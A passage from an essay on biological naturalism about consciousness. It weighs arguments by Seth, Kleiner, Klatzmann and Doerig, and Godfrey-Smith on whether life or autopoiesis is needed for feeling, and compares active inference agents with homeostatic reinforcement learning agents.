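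Seth also mentions Wanja Wiese's (2024) account, which starts from the free energy principle and reaches a different condition. Roughly, a system's physical dynamics must match its computational dynamics. In a brain, the neurons that represent heat might act directly on those that represent thirst. In an ordinary computer, a processor fetches the numbers for heat and thirst from memory, calculates, and writes the results back, so the numbers influence each other only in the description of the program. An active inference agent running on an ordinary computer would presumably fail this condition, but it is less obvious that only a living cell could meet it.

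### Properties that machines might share

*Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner's commentary on Seth's article, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to life. Engineers already use predictive processing and the free energy principle to build AI systems. Some experimental chips run in continuous time and depend on fine-grained timing. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had industrial uses in mind when he proposed *mortal computation*, in which a program cannot outlive the hardware it runs on.

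One of Seth's own examples supports Kleiner. The engineer Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary procedure to find designs for reconfigurable chips. Some of the resulting chips worked only because of where their components lay relative to the power supply, and others worked only near a particular room temperature. The chips' behavior was inseparable from their physical makeup, but nobody would call them alive.

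Kleiner concludes that biological naturalists must either tie consciousness to a property that machines can have, in which case they may soon have to attribute life to some machines, or keep falling back on whatever machines can't yet do. Seth could probably accept the first option, since he says that life need not be carbon-based. Autopoiesis is his best candidate for a property that ordinary machines lack. He notes that even synthetic biology, which comes closest to designing autopoietic systems, has so far modified existing cells rather than building them from scratch. This limit reflects current engineering and might not last.

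Kleiner defines biological naturalism without mentioning life. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed in 1967 that being able to feel pain is having the right formal organisation, which he described as a kind of abstract computing machine. Kleiner allows any mathematical description in place of Putnam's machine, and defines biological naturalism as the claim that no such description captures what all creatures that feel pain have in common. On this view, since engineers generally build things from formal descriptions, an artefact's design alone could not make it able to feel.

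The definition avoids the dilemma, but it rules out a complete formula for feeling and does not explain what metabolism contributes. Equations for predictive regulation could then describe at most part of what feeling requires, which is a problem for anyone who, like Seth, hoped to explain feelings by their mechanisms.

Other responses question whether the boundary can hold. *Diverse Intelligence*, another reply to Seth, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material and unexpected abilities in very simple systems, and calls it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness could be made of. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) summarises an intermediate view from Milinkovic and Aru, who suggest that consciousness may need a biological style of computation, one that mixes discrete and continuous processes, has no clean separation between levels, and is shaped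 by the system's energy supply. A non-biological system could in principle have all of these features. Seth titled his response to the commentators *The Stuff Matters*, so they evidently did not persuade him to drop his central claim.

Seth is closer to Solms on one point than the titles suggest. He says he is neutral on whether the special properties of living matter could turn out to be functions at a finer level of detail, and that life would matter either way. Much of their disagreement is then about how detailed the functional description has to be. The forager, for example, fits the functional description "keeps several needs within bounds" but not the more detailed one "turns nutrients into its own membrane".

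### Looking for evidence that life matters

In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel divides biological naturalism into two "flavors" and finds neither entirely compelling. The first is that computers built along familiar lines can't achieve some crucial kind of function or behaviour. In *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) make a similar division and ask which views an experiment could test. On what they call Type B views, biology matters because it allows some information processing that nothing else can do. On Type A views, a machine could do all the same processing and still not be conscious, because it was made of the wrong material.

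They argue that no experiment could support a Type A view. If surgeons replaced part of a patient's brain with a chip that did exactly the same processing, the patient would still report being thirsty and behave as before. A Type A theorist might say that the thirst had gone, but no test could show this, because every test of consciousness ultimately relies on reports or other behaviour.

Seth discusses an older version of this thought experiment, in which silicon parts replace a person's neurons one at a time. One of his replies, taken from the philosopher Ned Block, is that the person's experience might change without the person noticing. That may be true, but then the person's reports would not reveal the change. Seth also replies that such replacements are probably impossible, given how much else neurons do, and this moves him towards Type B.

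The argument about testing also has limits. Klatzmann and Doerig accept that a Type A view could be true, and the same experiment can't show that the patient with the chip still feels thirst. It only shows that behaviour can never provide evidence that the patient has stopped feeling it.

A Type B theorist can look for evidence but has more to explain. Klatzmann and Doerig say that a defender of autopoiesis must specify which capacities it makes possible and how these affect conscious processing. For thirst, one might interrupt a process by which neurons maintain themselves and see whether the brain's handling of thirst changes and the feeling disappears. Lane's suggestion that anaesthetics work by disrupting mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, is roughly this kind of claim. Even if it is right, it would show only that human brains need working mitochondria to be conscious.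 Other systems might not, just as calculators do arithmetic without the mitochondria that human brains need for it.

A difference between brains and computers need not matter for consciousness. Brains vary continuously, while digital computers store numbers with limited precision, and in a chaotic system a tiny rounding error can grow until the simulation no longer follows the original. Klatzmann and Doerig point out that the same is true of the weather. Simulated hurricanes still have realistic sizes, speeds and eyes. A simulated brain might likewise depart from the original moment by moment but preserve whatever matters for feeling, or it might lose it.

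### The same body with either algorithm

None of these arguments depends on whether the agent uses active inference or homeostatic reinforcement learning. Suppose one agent of each kind is placed in the same grid with a water level of 2, and the same instruction ends either agent's run when its level reaches zero. If both programs are then moved into identical robots, both will stop when the battery is flat. If feeling requires a real physical need, neither agent can feel in the grid, and this requirement gives no reason to deny feeling to only one of the robots. If feeling requires autopoiesis, neither agent can feel in the grid or in a robot.

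Seth traces free energy down to metabolism, but this link gives active inference no clear advantage in an artificial agent. The forager's program only calculates a number called free energy, and lowering that number does nothing to keep the computer intact. Nearly the same connection could also apply to the reward learner, since its drive can be written as surprise plus a constant.

Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, thinks that life is necessary for consciousness but rejects the predictive theory. The male funnel-web spider spends almost all its life in a den, ambushing prey, and staying there keeps its world predictable. But it has to leave to mate. If leaving gives it a one-in-ten chance of fathering 100 young and otherwise kills it, it will father ten young on average, compared with none if it stays. Natural selection will therefore favour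 leaving, even though it is the less predictable choice.

Seth answers such cases by saying that living things must let some things change to keep others the same. Godfrey-Smith responds that reproduction isn't about keeping things the same, and that the spider in its den already maintains homeostasis perfectly well. The example therefore counts equally against an agent that only reduces drive. A designer could fix either problem by hand, giving the active inference agent a prior preference for mating or the drive-reducing agent a setpoint for it.

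Godfrey-Smith's other example is harder to fix in this way. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea all at once, and the timing can be good or bad, but the coral never finds out which. It gets no later signal that an active inference agent could compare with its predictions or that a reward learner could use to compute a reward.
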